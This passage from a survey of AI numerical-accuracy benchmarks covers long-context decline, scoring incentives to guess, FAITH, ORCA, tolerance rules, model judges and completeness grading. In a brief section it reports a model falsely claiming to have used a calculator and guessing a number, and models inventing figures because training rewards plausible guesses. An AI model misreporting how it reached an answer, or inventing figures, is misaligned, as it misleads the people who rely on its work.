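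Some models also lost points because they used up their token limit while reasoning and never answered. At 256,000 tokens, this happened to Gemini 2.5 Pro on 64% of questions and to Gemini 3 Pro on 45%.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), GPT-5.4 started to decline at around 40,000 tokens. In *LCM* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 deteriorated steeply beyond 65,000 tokens and scored below 20 on the longest documents, which ran to a million tokens. In *LongHarness Bench*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 questions on documents of 128,000 tokens. It scored 64% when it read the text directly, and between 70% and 86% with software that let it search the text or split it among several model calls. With only 50 questions, the 64% has a margin of error of about 13 points, so that score is not clearly better than Gemini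 3 Pro's 62.4. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

### The incentive to guess

The first stage of training makes a model that loses count less likely to decline to answer, because it rewards predicting how a text continues. After "second-quarter revenue was", a plausible amount is a better prediction than an admission of ignorance. Similarly, when Claude 3.5 Haiku ran without its usual chat format, it continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", although it had no information about that name.

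Later training teaches chat models to decline questions they cannot answer. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku has internal features that favour declining by default, and others, active for familiar names, that suppress them. This suppression can misfire when the model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. A well-known company's name might prompt a guess at a missing revenue figure in the same way, although the study did not test this.

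The model can also invent a number when a calculation is beyond its ability. When asked for the cosine of 23,423, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. The trace contained no sign of a calculation, so the number appears to have been a guess, which counts as an invented number under the definition used here.

Scoring can strengthen the incentive to guess. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and a refusal both earn zero, guessing is never worse than refusing. If a wrong answer instead loses *c* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). The model should therefore answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right when the penalty is one point, or more than 75% likely when the penalty is three.

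In the Oolong study, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions on documents of 256,000 tokens and got 44.5% of those right. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% but got 52.8% of those right.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, as a share of all questions | 37% | 17% |
| Wrong | 46% | 15% |
| No answer | 17% | 68% |
| Score with no penalty | 37 | 17 |
| Score with a one-point penalty | −9 | +2 |

GPT-5 leads by 20 points under ordinary scoring but trails by 11 if wrong answers are penalized. The second ranking is probably more useful to a manager who will act on the figures. Bertsch and colleagues treat the refusals mainly as a failure and suggest that GPT-5.2 would score better if it attempted more questions. That is true under their scoring, but training a model to do well on such a benchmark would train it to guess.

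### Recovering numbers from annual reports

FAITH tests models directly on financial tables, which Oolong has little to do with. Zhang and colleagues hide numbers in sentences from the part of each annual report where managers discuss the results, and the model has to restore them. It sees the report's tables, the sentence that introduces each table, and the sentences before and after the gap. It also gets a hint about the kind of answer needed, such as a percentage or an amount, and must explain its reasoning before it answers.

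A number qualifies only if it has a single correct value, agrees with the tables and can be worked out from them. To check the last condition, Zhang and colleagues had finance experts label 1,124 numbers from nine companies, and the experts judged that 300 could be worked out. Three language models then labelled the same numbers. When all three said a number could be worked out, the experts agreed in 276 of 287 cases. The main test therefore uses only numbers that all three models said could be worked out. There are 2,406 of these, from 453 large US companies whose reports had an average of 19 tables.

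The benchmark divides the numbers into four kinds. The table's examples come from the shop, and the scores are for the main test.

| Kind | Example | Numbers tested | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct lookup | South's 200 orders | 1,606 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| Comparison of one measure | Revenue growth of 5.5% | 635 | 94.0% | 82.6% | 90.4% |
| Two measures | Average order of $33.14 | 135 | 96.3% | 94.1% | 77.8% |
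| Three or more measures, or several steps | Volume effect of $500 | 10 | 90.0% | 80.0% | 30.0% |
| All | | 2,406 | 91.9% | 95.6% | 89.2% |

Weaker models did far worse. Llama 3.3 70B recovered 37% of the numbers, often because it gave the right digits with the wrong scale, such as "$150" for "$150 million". Correcting these scale errors would have raised its score to 57.7%.

The main test only partly supports Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that accuracy falls steadily as calculations get more complex. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on the two middle kinds of calculation than on lookups, and the drop on the most complex kind is based on only ten numbers. The decline is clearer among the 300 numbers that experts classified. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these fell from 93.9% on lookups to 87.9%, 72.7% and 37.5% as complexity increased, though the last figure is based on only eight numbers.

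The classification in the main test is also less reliable. It relies on the models that answered correctly, so numbers that every model got wrong are left unclassified. There seem to be 20 of these, because the four kinds add up to 2,386, and leaving them out makes the scores by kind slightly too high. Separately, Claude Sonnet 4's scores for the four kinds imply about 92% overall, not 95.6%, so one of the published figures is probably wrong.

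In one of the harder cases, a shopping centre was bought for $62.1 million, and the hidden number was the $20.2 million a fund had paid for its 90% interest. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90% of the price without subtracting the mortgage and answered $55.9 million. Gemini 2.5 Pro found in a table that an 18.1% share of the mortgage came to $7.2 million, and from this it calculated a total debt of $39.7 million. It subtracted the debt from the price and took 90% of the remainder, which gave $20.2 million. This involved some luck, because the debt is $39.78 million before rounding, and that figure would have given $20.1 million, which the benchmark would have marked wrong.

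### Everyday calculations

Rounding plays a much larger part in *The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025), which tested five chatbots in October 2025 on 500 everyday problems in subjects such as savings, health and physics. The reference answer for each problem came from a corresponding calculator on the Omni Calculator website. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 63.0% right, Grok 4 62.8%, DeepSeek V3.2 52.0%, ChatGPT-5 49.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45.2%.

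| Type of error | Share of all errors |
|---|---|
| Rounding or precision | 34.7% |
| Calculation | 33.4% |
| Wrong formula or method | 13.4% |
| Wrong assumption | 11.8% |
| Wrong inputs | 4.7% |
| Incomplete answer | 1.3% |
| Refusal | 0.6% |
| Hallucination | 0.1% |

Hallucination accounted for at most 1% of each model's errors. The five chatbots gave about 1,140 wrong answers in total, so 0.1% of those is roughly one answer.

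The low overall scores partly reflect strict marking. An answer had to match every digit the website displayed, so a body mass index of 31.8 was marked wrong because the calculator showed 31.9. Other errors were more serious, such as ChatGPT-5's answer for $50,000 invested for 18 months at 5%, compounded weekly, which was $16.38 too high. Some reference answers are debatable. One estimates a puppy's adult weight by dividing its current weight by its age in weeks and multiplying by 52, and a model that used a different rule of thumb was marked wrong. Most of the research team works for the company behind the calculators, which has an interest in showing that chatbots calculate badly. The team used the ordinary chat interfaces, some of which can run code, so the results may not reflect calculation in text alone.

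FAITH and ORCA define hallucination differently, so their rates are not directly comparable. FAITH (Zhang and colleagues) counts every number that does not match the source report. ORCA (Herambourg and colleagues) counts only invented data, constants or references, and puts wrong sums and formulas in other categories. The definition used here includes any wrong sum stated as a finding. Under this definition, about 29% of the answers in ORCA are numerical hallucinations if all rounding errors are excused as harmless, and about 45% if none are.

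The tasks also differ. ORCA's questions supply nearly all the inputs, so a model has little to look up and little reason to invent anything. FAITH surrounds each answer with thousands of characters of similar figures, so a model can easily take a real number from the wrong place. The incentive to guess should matter most when the answer is missing from the data, but neither test includes such a question. ORCA's low rate of invention is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would behave if a manager asked about advertising costs that the database does not record.

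### Are the limits fundamental?

Ni argues that these weaknesses are fundamental because they come from the models' design: how they split numbers, how they represent position and order, and how rarely long numbers appear in their training data. Ni tested this argument on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3. When the numbers were longer than usual, accuracy on basic number tasks fell from 76.6% to 40.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 82.2% to 50.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

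Those results show that answers in text become unreliable as numbers get longer, but not that the limit is fixed. Extended reasoning raised Gemini 3's score to 85.0% on the same long numbers with the same tokenizer. Some of Ni's other scores are questionable. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.7% on grade-school word problems, but 85.5% on a version with an extra clause that should have made them harder. Gemini 3 with minimal reasoning scored 26.4%, although Ni notes that leading models exceed 95% on the problems this test is derived from. These scores more likely reflect a fault in reading or grading the answers than an inability to do simple sums.

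The newest models make few elementary mistakes. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of prompts correctly without tools. The prompts were chosen because earlier models had failed them or close variants. People without calculators, tested on a quarter of these prompts, got 90.8% right. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers involved reading images. But only 12 of the 544 prompts test plain arithmetic, so the results are better evidence about simple tasks in general than about arithmetic.

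The word "fundamental" is therefore too strong for short calculations. It is easier to defend for long ones, where the best recent Oolong score for a model reading the data directly is still 64%, although scores are rising. Ni's practical objections hold up better. Developers have to choose a tokenizer before they train a model, so they cannot easily fix a poor choice afterwards, and extended reasoning uses many more tokens to reach a sum that may still be wrong. If the model writes a short program instead, it avoids most of the arithmetic but still has to choose the right rows and formula.

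## Scoring factuality: whether the stated numbers are right

The easiest answer to score is a single number. If the question is "What was revenue in the second quarter?" and the reference answer is $11,600, a short program can compare the agent's reply with it. The benchmark's designers still have to decide which replies count as matching $11,600.

### Matching a single number

The program first normalises the reply, converting it to the same format and unit as the reference, so that "$11,600", "11600.00" and "11.6 thousand dollars" all count as the same amount. Percentages are harder, because an agent may write revenue growth as 5.5%, 5.5 or 0.055. A program that handles this by ignoring scale will also accept "$11.6 million", a thousand times the shop's revenue.

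The program then applies a tolerance, the largest error it will accept. For a stated number *x* and a reference *r*, the usual rules are:

- absolute tolerance: |*x* − *r*| ≤ *a*
- relative tolerance: |*x* − *r*| ≤ *t* × |*r*|

If the reference answer is $11,600, an absolute tolerance of $50 accepts any reply from $11,550 to $11,650, while a relative tolerance of 5% accepts any from $11,020 to $12,180. A relative tolerance suits a benchmark whose answers range from a few dollars to billions, but it allows no error when the reference is zero, so it needs to be combined with a small absolute tolerance.

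A tolerance that looks strict for a total can be very loose for the change in that total. Suppose revenue rose from $11,000 to $11,600, but the agent reports the new total as $12,100. That is 4.3% too high, so it passes at a 5% tolerance, but it implies that revenue grew by 10% when it grew by 5.5%. If the starting figure is right, the percentage error in the change equals the percentage error in the total times the total divided by the change, which here is 4.3% × 11,600 / 600, or about 83%. To get the rise right to within 5%, the agent would need to get the total right to within $30, or about 0.26%.

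A loose tolerance can also accept the wrong quantity. An agent that mistakenly reports the first quarter's $11,000 is off by 5.2%, and the false average order of $35 is off by 5.6%. Both answers fail at a 5% tolerance but pass at 6%.

*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) measured how much wider tolerances weaken error detection in company accounts. Panda took the financial statements of 43 large US companies and made 1,942 copies, each with one wrong figure, usually off by 0.5% to 20%. A program then checked 15 accounting rules, including that assets equal liabilities plus equity, and flagged any mismatch larger than the tolerance.

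| Tolerance | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 52.8% |
| 1% | 38.6% |
| 5% | 21.5% |
| 10% | 13.0% |
| 20% | 3.7% |

The program missed nearly half of the errors even at the tightest setting, because none of the 15 rules covered the altered figure. It raised no false alarms on the unaltered statements at any setting, so widening the tolerance only made it miss more errors. Most data are messier than these statements, which Panda had selected and adjusted to be exactly consistent. Still, a tolerance is needed mainly to allow for rounding, and FAITH's rule handles that directly by rounding both numbers to the coarser precision of the two.

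Tolerance is harder to define precisely when a language model does the matching. *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (2026) prompts the model to accept approximate matches, such as 4.8 for "5". This is ordinary rounding in most claims, but if growth was 4.8%, a claim that it reached its 5% target is false.

### Why comparing the wording fails

Agents usually reply in sentences, and older grading software compares the wording of a reply with the wording of a reference answer. SacreBLEU counts the short runs of words that the two texts share. BERTScore uses a small language model to measure how similar their words are in meaning. Neither is well suited to checking numbers. If the reference is "Revenue rose by $600 last quarter", the wrong reply "Revenue rose by $6,000 last quarter" shares nearly every word with it, while the correct reply "Sales were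 up six hundred dollars" shares none.

Wolff and Hulsebos (2025), in *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?*, give examples from questions about tables.

| Reference answer | Number in the reply | SacreBLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,375 (a city's population) | 1,375 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 1,375 | 45,000 | 0.0 | 0.81 |
| Since 1908 (a football team's age) | 1908, so 91 years by 1999 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
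| Since 1908 | 1974, so 25 years by 1999 | 1.0 | 0.82 |

In the football example, the wrong reply scores higher on both measures. To check whether this was typical, Wolff and Hulsebos had a model write 350 replies. They showed it the table row with the correct value for half of the replies, and for the rest they replaced that value with another from the same column, so that the reply would be wrong but plausible. The scores of right and wrong replies overlapped so heavily that no cut-off could separate them.

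A model judge did much better. Wolff and Hulsebos gave Qwen2.5, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, the question, the reply and the reference answer, and asked whether the two answers matched. It accepted 95.8% of the right replies and rejected 99.2% of the wrong ones. This was an easy test, because a random value from the same column is often far from the correct one (for example, 45,000 instead of 1,375). The judge also only had to compare two answers, not check them against the table.

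### Splitting long answers into claims

A reference answer is less useful for grading a long report, which may contain dozens of correct numbers that the reference does not mention. The usual solution is to split the report into claims, check each one against the source, and give the share that is correct. Min and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 under the name FActScore. If an answer has *M* claims and claim *i* gets a score *F<sub>i</sub>* between 0 and 1, then:

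factuality = (*F*<sub>1</sub> + *F*<sub>2</sub> + … + *F<sub>M</sub>*) / *M*

When every claim is simply right or wrong, this is the same as precision.

The factuality score depends on how finely the grader splits an answer into claims. The agent that reported a flat $35 average order got three of its four claims right, or 75%. If the grader splits "The average order stayed at $35" into a figure for each quarter and a claim of no change, the score falls to three out of six, or 50%. If it merges "Revenue rose by $600" with "a rise of 5.5%", the score is two out of three, or 67%. Factuality scores from two benchmarks are therefore hard to compare unless both split answers in the same way.

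*LOOMSUM* (Zhou, You and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to financial reports that mix text and tables. A model judge rates each claim from 1 to 5 on up to three questions: whether the source supports its numbers, whether it supports the interpretation, and whether it supports the link between them. The software converts each rating to a score between 0 and 1. A correct value with the wrong measure, company, unit or period loses credit, so "North took $4,400" would not get full marks.

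If a claim combines a number with an interpretation, only its lowest score counts. For example, both numbers are correct in "South's average order rose by $2, which lifted its revenue to $4,400", but South's revenue fell. If the judge gives 5 for the numbers, 2 for the interpretation and 1 for the link, these scores convert to 1, 0.25 and 0, so the claim gets 0. An average would give it 0.42, even though its main message is false.

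Zhou and colleagues compared the judge's ratings with three people's ratings. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.63 for links, 0.52 for numbers and 0.31 for interpretations. The result for numbers is disappointing, because checking a number against its source should be the least subjective of the three tasks. A summary can also score high on factuality despite omissions. On one Chinese dataset, the most factual summaries came from TextRank, a 2004 program that copies sentences from the source and, in this test, left out much of the important content.

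Other systems tie each part of a claim more closely to the table. The prompts in *SciLens* (2026), a system for checking scientific claims, separate the parts of a claim that can be checked against a table from background such as motives and definitions. The model must then match each checkable part to a row, column and unit, and write out the calculation for any average, ratio or difference. *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* is more lenient, because its prompt says that an unverifiable side remark should not outweigh a supported main claim. Under that rule, "Revenue rose by $600, helped by advertising" could pass even though the shop's database has no record of advertising.

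### Checking claims with code

A judge that checks a sum by reading the table can make the same errors as an agent working in text. The alternative is to turn each claim into a small program and run it on the data. For "Most second-quarter orders came from South", the program would divide 200 by 350 and test whether the result is more than half. The result is 57%, so the claim is true.

*From Tables to Quantified Statements* (Eida, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 100 made-up tables of 15 rows each. Four open-weight models each wrote up to 20 statements per table, using words such as "all", "most" and "no". A model then wrote a Python function to check each statement. This model received the column names but not the values, so it could not hard-code the answer.

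The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 100% on what Eida and colleagues call grounding because it referred only to values and categories in the tables, but just 48.7% of its statements were true. A check that merely looks for each number in the source would have passed all of them. Human annotators agreed with 97.5% of the automatic verdicts for the strongest model, GPT-OSS-120B. The tables were small and had clearly named columns, which makes the right program easier to write than for a company database. The smaller models also seem to have written their own checking functions, so faulty checks may explain part of Llama's low score.

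### From sentences to database queries

Gupta, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *BI-Bench*, extend the idea to business databases and to questions that have no reference answer. Their grading works as follows:

1. Software splits the agent's answer into sentences.
2. A language model turns each sentence into questions that the database can answer.
3. The system translates each question into SQL, runs the query and puts the result into words.
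4. A model compares these results with the sentence and marks it correct or incorrect.
5. If there is a mismatch, a model rephrases the questions, the check runs up to two more times, and the consensus decides.

The factuality score is the share of sentences that pass.

To check the sentence "The average order stayed at $35", the system might request the average order value in each quarter. If the query divides total revenue by total orders, it returns $27.50 and $33.14, and the sentence fails. If it takes a simple average of the two regional values instead, it returns $35 for both quarters, and the sentence passes. In that case the grader has repeated the agent's mistake, and nothing corrects it because only a mismatch triggers a retest.

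Gupta and colleagues also score how well the whole answer addresses the question, because a false sentence can undermine a true one. In their example, a user asks which division of a company has the highest attrition, the rate at which employees leave. The system correctly replies that Sales has the highest rate, at 25%. It then adds that the top three divisions are Marketing, Research and HR, which is false and contradicts the first sentence. The reply scores 50% when measured by its share of correct sentences.

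To penalise the contradiction, a model judge first scores how well the correct sentences would answer the question by themselves, and then does the same for the incorrect ones. Each gets 0, 0.5 or 1. The judge also sets a penalty of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 for the degree of conflict. The overall score is:

score = correct part × (1 − penalty × incorrect part)

Both parts of the attrition reply answer the question directly, so each gets 1, but they fully contradict each other. The score is therefore 1 × (1 − 0.9 × 1) = 0.1, which rounds to 0. The prompt in the paper's appendix sets the top penalty at 1 instead of 0.9, which gives the same rounded score. If the false sentence had given a wrong figure without contradicting the answer, the penalty would have been 0.1 and the score 0.9, which rounds to 1. The formula penalizes contradictions heavily, but some other errors don't lower the rounded score,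 so it can't replace the factuality score.

Gupta and colleagues checked the system against two human experts on 22 questions. The experts agreed about factuality on 20 of them (90.9%), and the system matched their score on 16 of those 20 (80.0%). With so few questions, the true match rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. The experts could also see the system's own queries and results while grading, which may have biased their scores towards the system's. All 22 questions asked what had happened. Gupta and colleagues say they are still working on factuality checks for answers that explain or predict.

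### How often model judges err

Researchers can test a judge by planting errors in correct work and counting how many it catches. *MBABench* did this with reference solutions to its finance tasks. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received the altered workbook, the reference solution and the rubric. It caught 50 of the 54 planted errors, including all 11 that affected accuracy, such as wrong final calculations and flipped signs. The four it missed concerned colour schemes and formulas that would break when copied.

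Agents' own workbooks were harder to judge, because they can differ from the reference solution and still be right. The judge's marks matched 92% of the 408 expert annotations. It agreed with the experts on whether the final calculations were correct for 21 of 24 workbooks. It also caught an error that comparing numbers would have missed. An agent had added up the wrong four quarters, but the quarterly figures were so similar that the result matched the reference.

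Agreement was lower for written analysis. In *From Comprehension to Reasoning*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had two financial experts review half of the samples that a model judge had graded in a benchmark of Chinese financial research. The agreement rate was 83.7%. The researchers also cite a close correlation between the judge's marks and two text-similarity scores, including BERTScore. This is poor evidence that the judge handles numbers well, since BERTScore barely distinguishes 1,375 from 45,000. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, also helped write the benchmark and was one of the models the benchmark ranked.

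A judge that does well on one kind of test may do worse on another. In *Investigating Table-to-Text Generation Capabilities of LLMs in Real-World Information Seeking Scenarios* (2023), two specialised models beat a GPT-4 judge at classifying ready-made claims about tables, but the GPT-4 judge's ratings of generated text were closer to human ratings.

Planted errors reveal what a judge misses, but not how often it marks correct claims as wrong. False alarms matter more as agents improve. Suppose a share *P* of an agent's claims are correct, and the judge wrongly flags a share *f* of those and catches a share *s* of the incorrect ones. The measured factuality is then:

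*m* = *P*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *P*)(1 − *s*)

The judge that Wolff and Hulsebos tested marked 4.2% of correct claims as wrong (*f*) and 99.2% of incorrect claims as wrong (*s*). If 70% of an agent's claims were correct, this judge would report about 67%, which is close. If 99% were correct, it would report about 95%, making the agent's error rate look about five times as high as it is. About four in five of the reported errors would be the judge's own mistakes.

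If a benchmark's designers know the rates *s* and *f*, they can correct the score with *P* = (*m* − 1 + *s*) / (*s* − *f*). The correction cannot be used when *s* and *f* are equal, because the judge's verdict is then unrelated to whether the claim is true.

### Correct statements flagged as wrong

Panda found this kind of failure in 13 of 14 complete model runs. It excluded a fifteenth run, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, because too many requests failed. In this part of the study, the models received 43 clean sets of financial statements and 62 with one planted error each, without a reference answer or any tools. The prompt told them to verify a checklist of accounting relationships step by step and ignore small rounding differences.

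| Model | Planted errors caught | Clean statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% |

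Nine of the 14 runs flagged at least 95% of the clean statements, and seven flagged every statement they were given. F1, a common summary measure that combines precision and recall, hides this problem. A model that flags everything scores 74.3, while the program that checked 15 accounting rules scored only 68.1 on the same statements, although it raised no false alarms.

The models' arithmetic was mostly sound. In 39 of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, the discrepancy it reported was real but harmless. For example, it treated a partial list of Cisco's current assets as complete. It added cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and flagged a mismatch with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The other $16.8 billion was in assets that the simplified statement did not list, such as prepaid expenses.

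The prompt partly caused the false alarms, because its checklist included whether those three items add up to total current assets. Panda wrote another version that warns about missing items but has not yet compared the models on it, so the false alarm rates apply to only one prompt. The checklist may not fully explain the false alarms, since MiniMax M2.5 also flagged everything under two simpler prompts.

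Unrealistic decimals in the planted errors also inflated Claude Sonnet 4's perfect result. Many altered figures had odd decimals, such as $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions, and the model sometimes cited these as suspicious. When Panda rounded the altered figures to match the rest of the statement, the share of errors Claude caught fell from 100% to 79.0%, though it still raised no false alarms. Qwen 3's share fell from 93.5% to 83.9%, while Llama 4 Maverick's results did not change.

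A benchmark's designers also cannot assume that a newer model will judge better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both newer than Claude Sonnet 4, flagged every clean statement. Panda ran them through different software with different default settings, so the models may not be the cause. Either way, a judge needs retesting whenever the model or its settings change.

### Making judges more reliable

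Giving the judge a reference answer seems to help most. The judge that accepted 95.8% of right answers was an older and smaller model than most of those that flagged nearly every clean statement, but it only had to compare a reply with a known answer. The tasks differ too much to measure the benefit exactly. Many questions managers ask, such as why revenue changed, have no single reference answer.

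Another remedy is to let the judge run code. For example, in *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026), some prompts tell the model to write SQL or Python step by step, and a separate program runs the code and returns the results. Judges can also use tools to inspect files, as the judge in GDP.xlsx does. The best evidence for letting judges run code is the 97.5% agreement that Eida and colleagues report, though that result covers only small tables.

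*MBABench* lets its judge use tools to fetch particular sheets, ranges and formulas from workbooks that are too large to fit in a prompt.

| | Judge with tools | Judge without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Expert annotations | 221 | 187 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.89 | 0.83 |

Balanced accuracy averages the judge's success rate on passes and on failures, so a judge cannot score well by passing nearly everything. The judge with tools scored higher than the judge without tools on this measure, but lower on plain accuracy. Because the two versions graded different workbooks, the comparison doesn't show whether tools made the judge more accurate, only that the judge with tools could handle large files.

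Code would probably not have prevented the false alarms in the financial statements. As Panda points out, a calculator would only have confirmed that Cisco's three listed items add up to $18.2 billion. The judge needed to recognise that the list was incomplete. Graders can make this easier by allowing a third verdict, "not enough information", for claims that the data can neither support nor refute. *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* requires that verdict when the relevant figures are missing from the table. The rule is sensible, but nobody has yet shown how far it reduces false alarms on financial statements.

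Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues used a second judge in their study of AI-written papers, and BI-Bench repeats its checks. In Panda's test, however, the seven runs that flagged everything came from four developers. A majority vote of all 14 runs would still have flagged at least 41 of the 43 clean statements.

Benchmark designers can also grade the method separately from the answer. For questions about market data, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues give one score for the final answer and another for whether the model retrieved the right fields and records. The second score can show when a correct number came from the wrong data.

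Whichever remedy they choose, designers should test the judge on both correct answers and planted errors, and publish both error rates. The test needs many examples, because even though Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms on 43 clean statements, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 8.2%. The main obstacle is expert time. Writing the rubric, planting the errors and annotating the workbooks for *MBABench* took five finance and business specialists more than 700 hours.

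## Scoring completeness: whether the answer leaves anything out

Before anyone can score completeness, someone has to decide what a full answer contains. A grader scoring factuality can find every claim by reading the answer, but can't find omissions that way. Deciding what to include is hard even for the two-region example. Its table holds 18 figures, and comparing each one with the others in its column gives 45 true statements about the shop. A manager who asks how sales changed wants perhaps half a dozen of them.

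Recall depends on which claims the list includes. The agent that reported a flat $35 average order got three of six expected claims right, so its recall was 50%. If the list covered only the shop's totals, it would have four claims, and the same answer would score 75%. A longer list that also included each region's change in orders and North's share of revenue would have nine claims, and the answer would score 33%.

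Benchmark designers usually define a full answer in one of three ways.

| Definition of a full answer | Question it suits | What an extra item usually means |
|---|---|---|
| A closed set: every item that meets a condition | "Which regions lost revenue?" | An error |
| A list of expected facts | "How did sales change?" | Something nobody asked for, or an error |
| An expert's set of insights | "What is interesting in this data?" | An error, or a discovery the expert missed |

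### Closed sets in GDP.xlsx

A completeness requirement is easiest to defend when it covers a closed set, because the data and the condition determine what belongs in the set. Of the 70 tasks in *GDP.xlsx*, 48 require at least one complete set. Professionals in 13 fields, including construction, healthcare and insurance, wrote the requests. Each request comes with one file, and the 58 Excel workbooks and 12 CSV files hold 2.18 million filled cells in total. The requests are short, and 58 of them never use the word "tab" or "sheet", so the agent has to work out where to look. It has up to an hour to work with Python and spreadsheet software, and only its final written response counts toward the score.

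The 70 rubrics contain 791 criteria of six forms.

| Form | Criteria | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 357 | A stated fact or value |
| Prohibition | 140 | Avoiding a named error, such as giving pounds instead of dollars |
| Conditional | 124 | Correct details for any item the answer includes |
| Completeness | 97 | Every item of a set |
| Exclusivity | 72 | No item outside the set |
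| Permissive | 1 | Nothing (it allows an optional remark) |

Conditional criteria prevent a single omission from counting against an agent several times. If it leaves out a lease, it doesn't also fail for leaving out that lease's details. The drawback is that an agent can meet these criteria by leaving things out. An empty answer would meet 263 of the 791 criteria, about a third, so the share of criteria met makes short answers look better than they are.

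A model judge grades each response in the same computing environment the agent used. It can open the file and run code to check a claim, but it must not complete the task itself or give credit for anything the response doesn't contain. It must write out its reasoning before each verdict.

One public task was to make a table of the leases in a rental property portfolio that had a discount about to end or a break clause the tenant could use to leave early. Nine leases qualified. Muse Spark 1.3, a Meta model, listed the six with expiring discounts but missed the three with usable break clauses. Those three were on another tab, where a filter hid one of them.

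- precision = 6/6 = 100%
- recall = 6/9 = 67%
- F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.67 / (1 + 0.67) = 0.8

The attempt failed because a completeness criterion required all nine leases. This seems right for a rent forecast, since the missing leases were the ones tenants could end.

GPT-6 Astra made a similar mistake with the data dictionary of a health study. It was asked for the codes that identify patients who had not left home in over four weeks or had arthritis. It gave only three of the eight codes for housebound patients, though all three had the right values. It also didn't say that the study's baseline form has no arthritis field, a point the rubric required. A complete answer sometimes has to report that something is missing from the data, and 14 of the 70 tasks involve a false premise or a question that the file can't fully answer.

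### All-or-nothing grading

GDP.xlsx ranks models by strict pass rate, where an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. Each model attempts every task five times, and the benchmark averages the pass rates of the 70 tasks. It excludes attempts that crash or run out of time, which may inflate slow models' scores.

When the benchmark launched on September 30, 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score, 38.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 30.3% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 29.1%. The median of the 20 configurations was 19.3%. (A configuration is a model with a particular reasoning setting.)

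An agent can score this low while meeting most criteria. If a rubric has *k* criteria and the agent meets each one independently with probability *q*, it passes with probability *q<sup>k</sup>*. The average rubric has about 11 criteria, so an agent that meets 92% of criteria would pass about 40% of the time (0.92<sup>11</sup> ≈ 0.40).

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Pass rate with 3 criteria | With 11 | With 30 |
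|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 64% | 19% | 1% |
| 92% | 78% | 40% | 8% |
| 98% | 94% | 80% | 55% |

Real failures tend to cluster, as they do in the steps of a long calculation. An agent that overlooks one tab may fail several criteria at once. For a given average share of criteria met, this clustering raises the pass rate. In the extreme case, an agent that met 92% of criteria would pass 92% of attempts and fail every criterion in the other 8%. The 40% is therefore only an illustration, and nobody can work out a model's real average from its pass rate.

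All-or-nothing grading is fairer for some tasks than for others. Someone who receives six of nine leases can't tell that three are missing without repeating the search, so the answer saves little work. A long report that misses one of 30 minor points may still be very useful. Surge AI, which made GDP.xlsx, also made *DAYJOB*, a set of longer professional assignments. Its tax section sets the pass mark at 95% of the rubric instead of 100%. If all criteria count equally, this makes no difference to rubrics with fewer than 20, because missing one of 19 leaves an agent below 95%. With 30 criteria, an agent can miss one and still pass. If it meets each criterion independently with a probability of 92%, its chance of passing rises from about 8% to about 30%.

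By late November 2026, Surge AI's leaderboard for GDP.xlsx listed 36 configurations. Gemini 4 Neon led with 43.1%, ahead of Gemini 4 Hydrogen (40.9%) and Gemini 4 Carbon (38.9%). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 32.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra 29.7%. The median had risen only to about 21%, although the longer list includes some older and smaller models. With 70 tasks, the standard error of the top score is up to 5.9 percentage points, so the leading Gemini models could easily rank differently on another set of tasks.

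All these scores come from requests chosen to be hard. Each author started from a workflow in which leading AI models had failed them, so an office that sends an agent its ordinary questions should see a higher pass rate. The selection may also have put some models at a disadvantage, if the authors were using those models or closely related ones when they noticed the failures.

### Lists of expected facts

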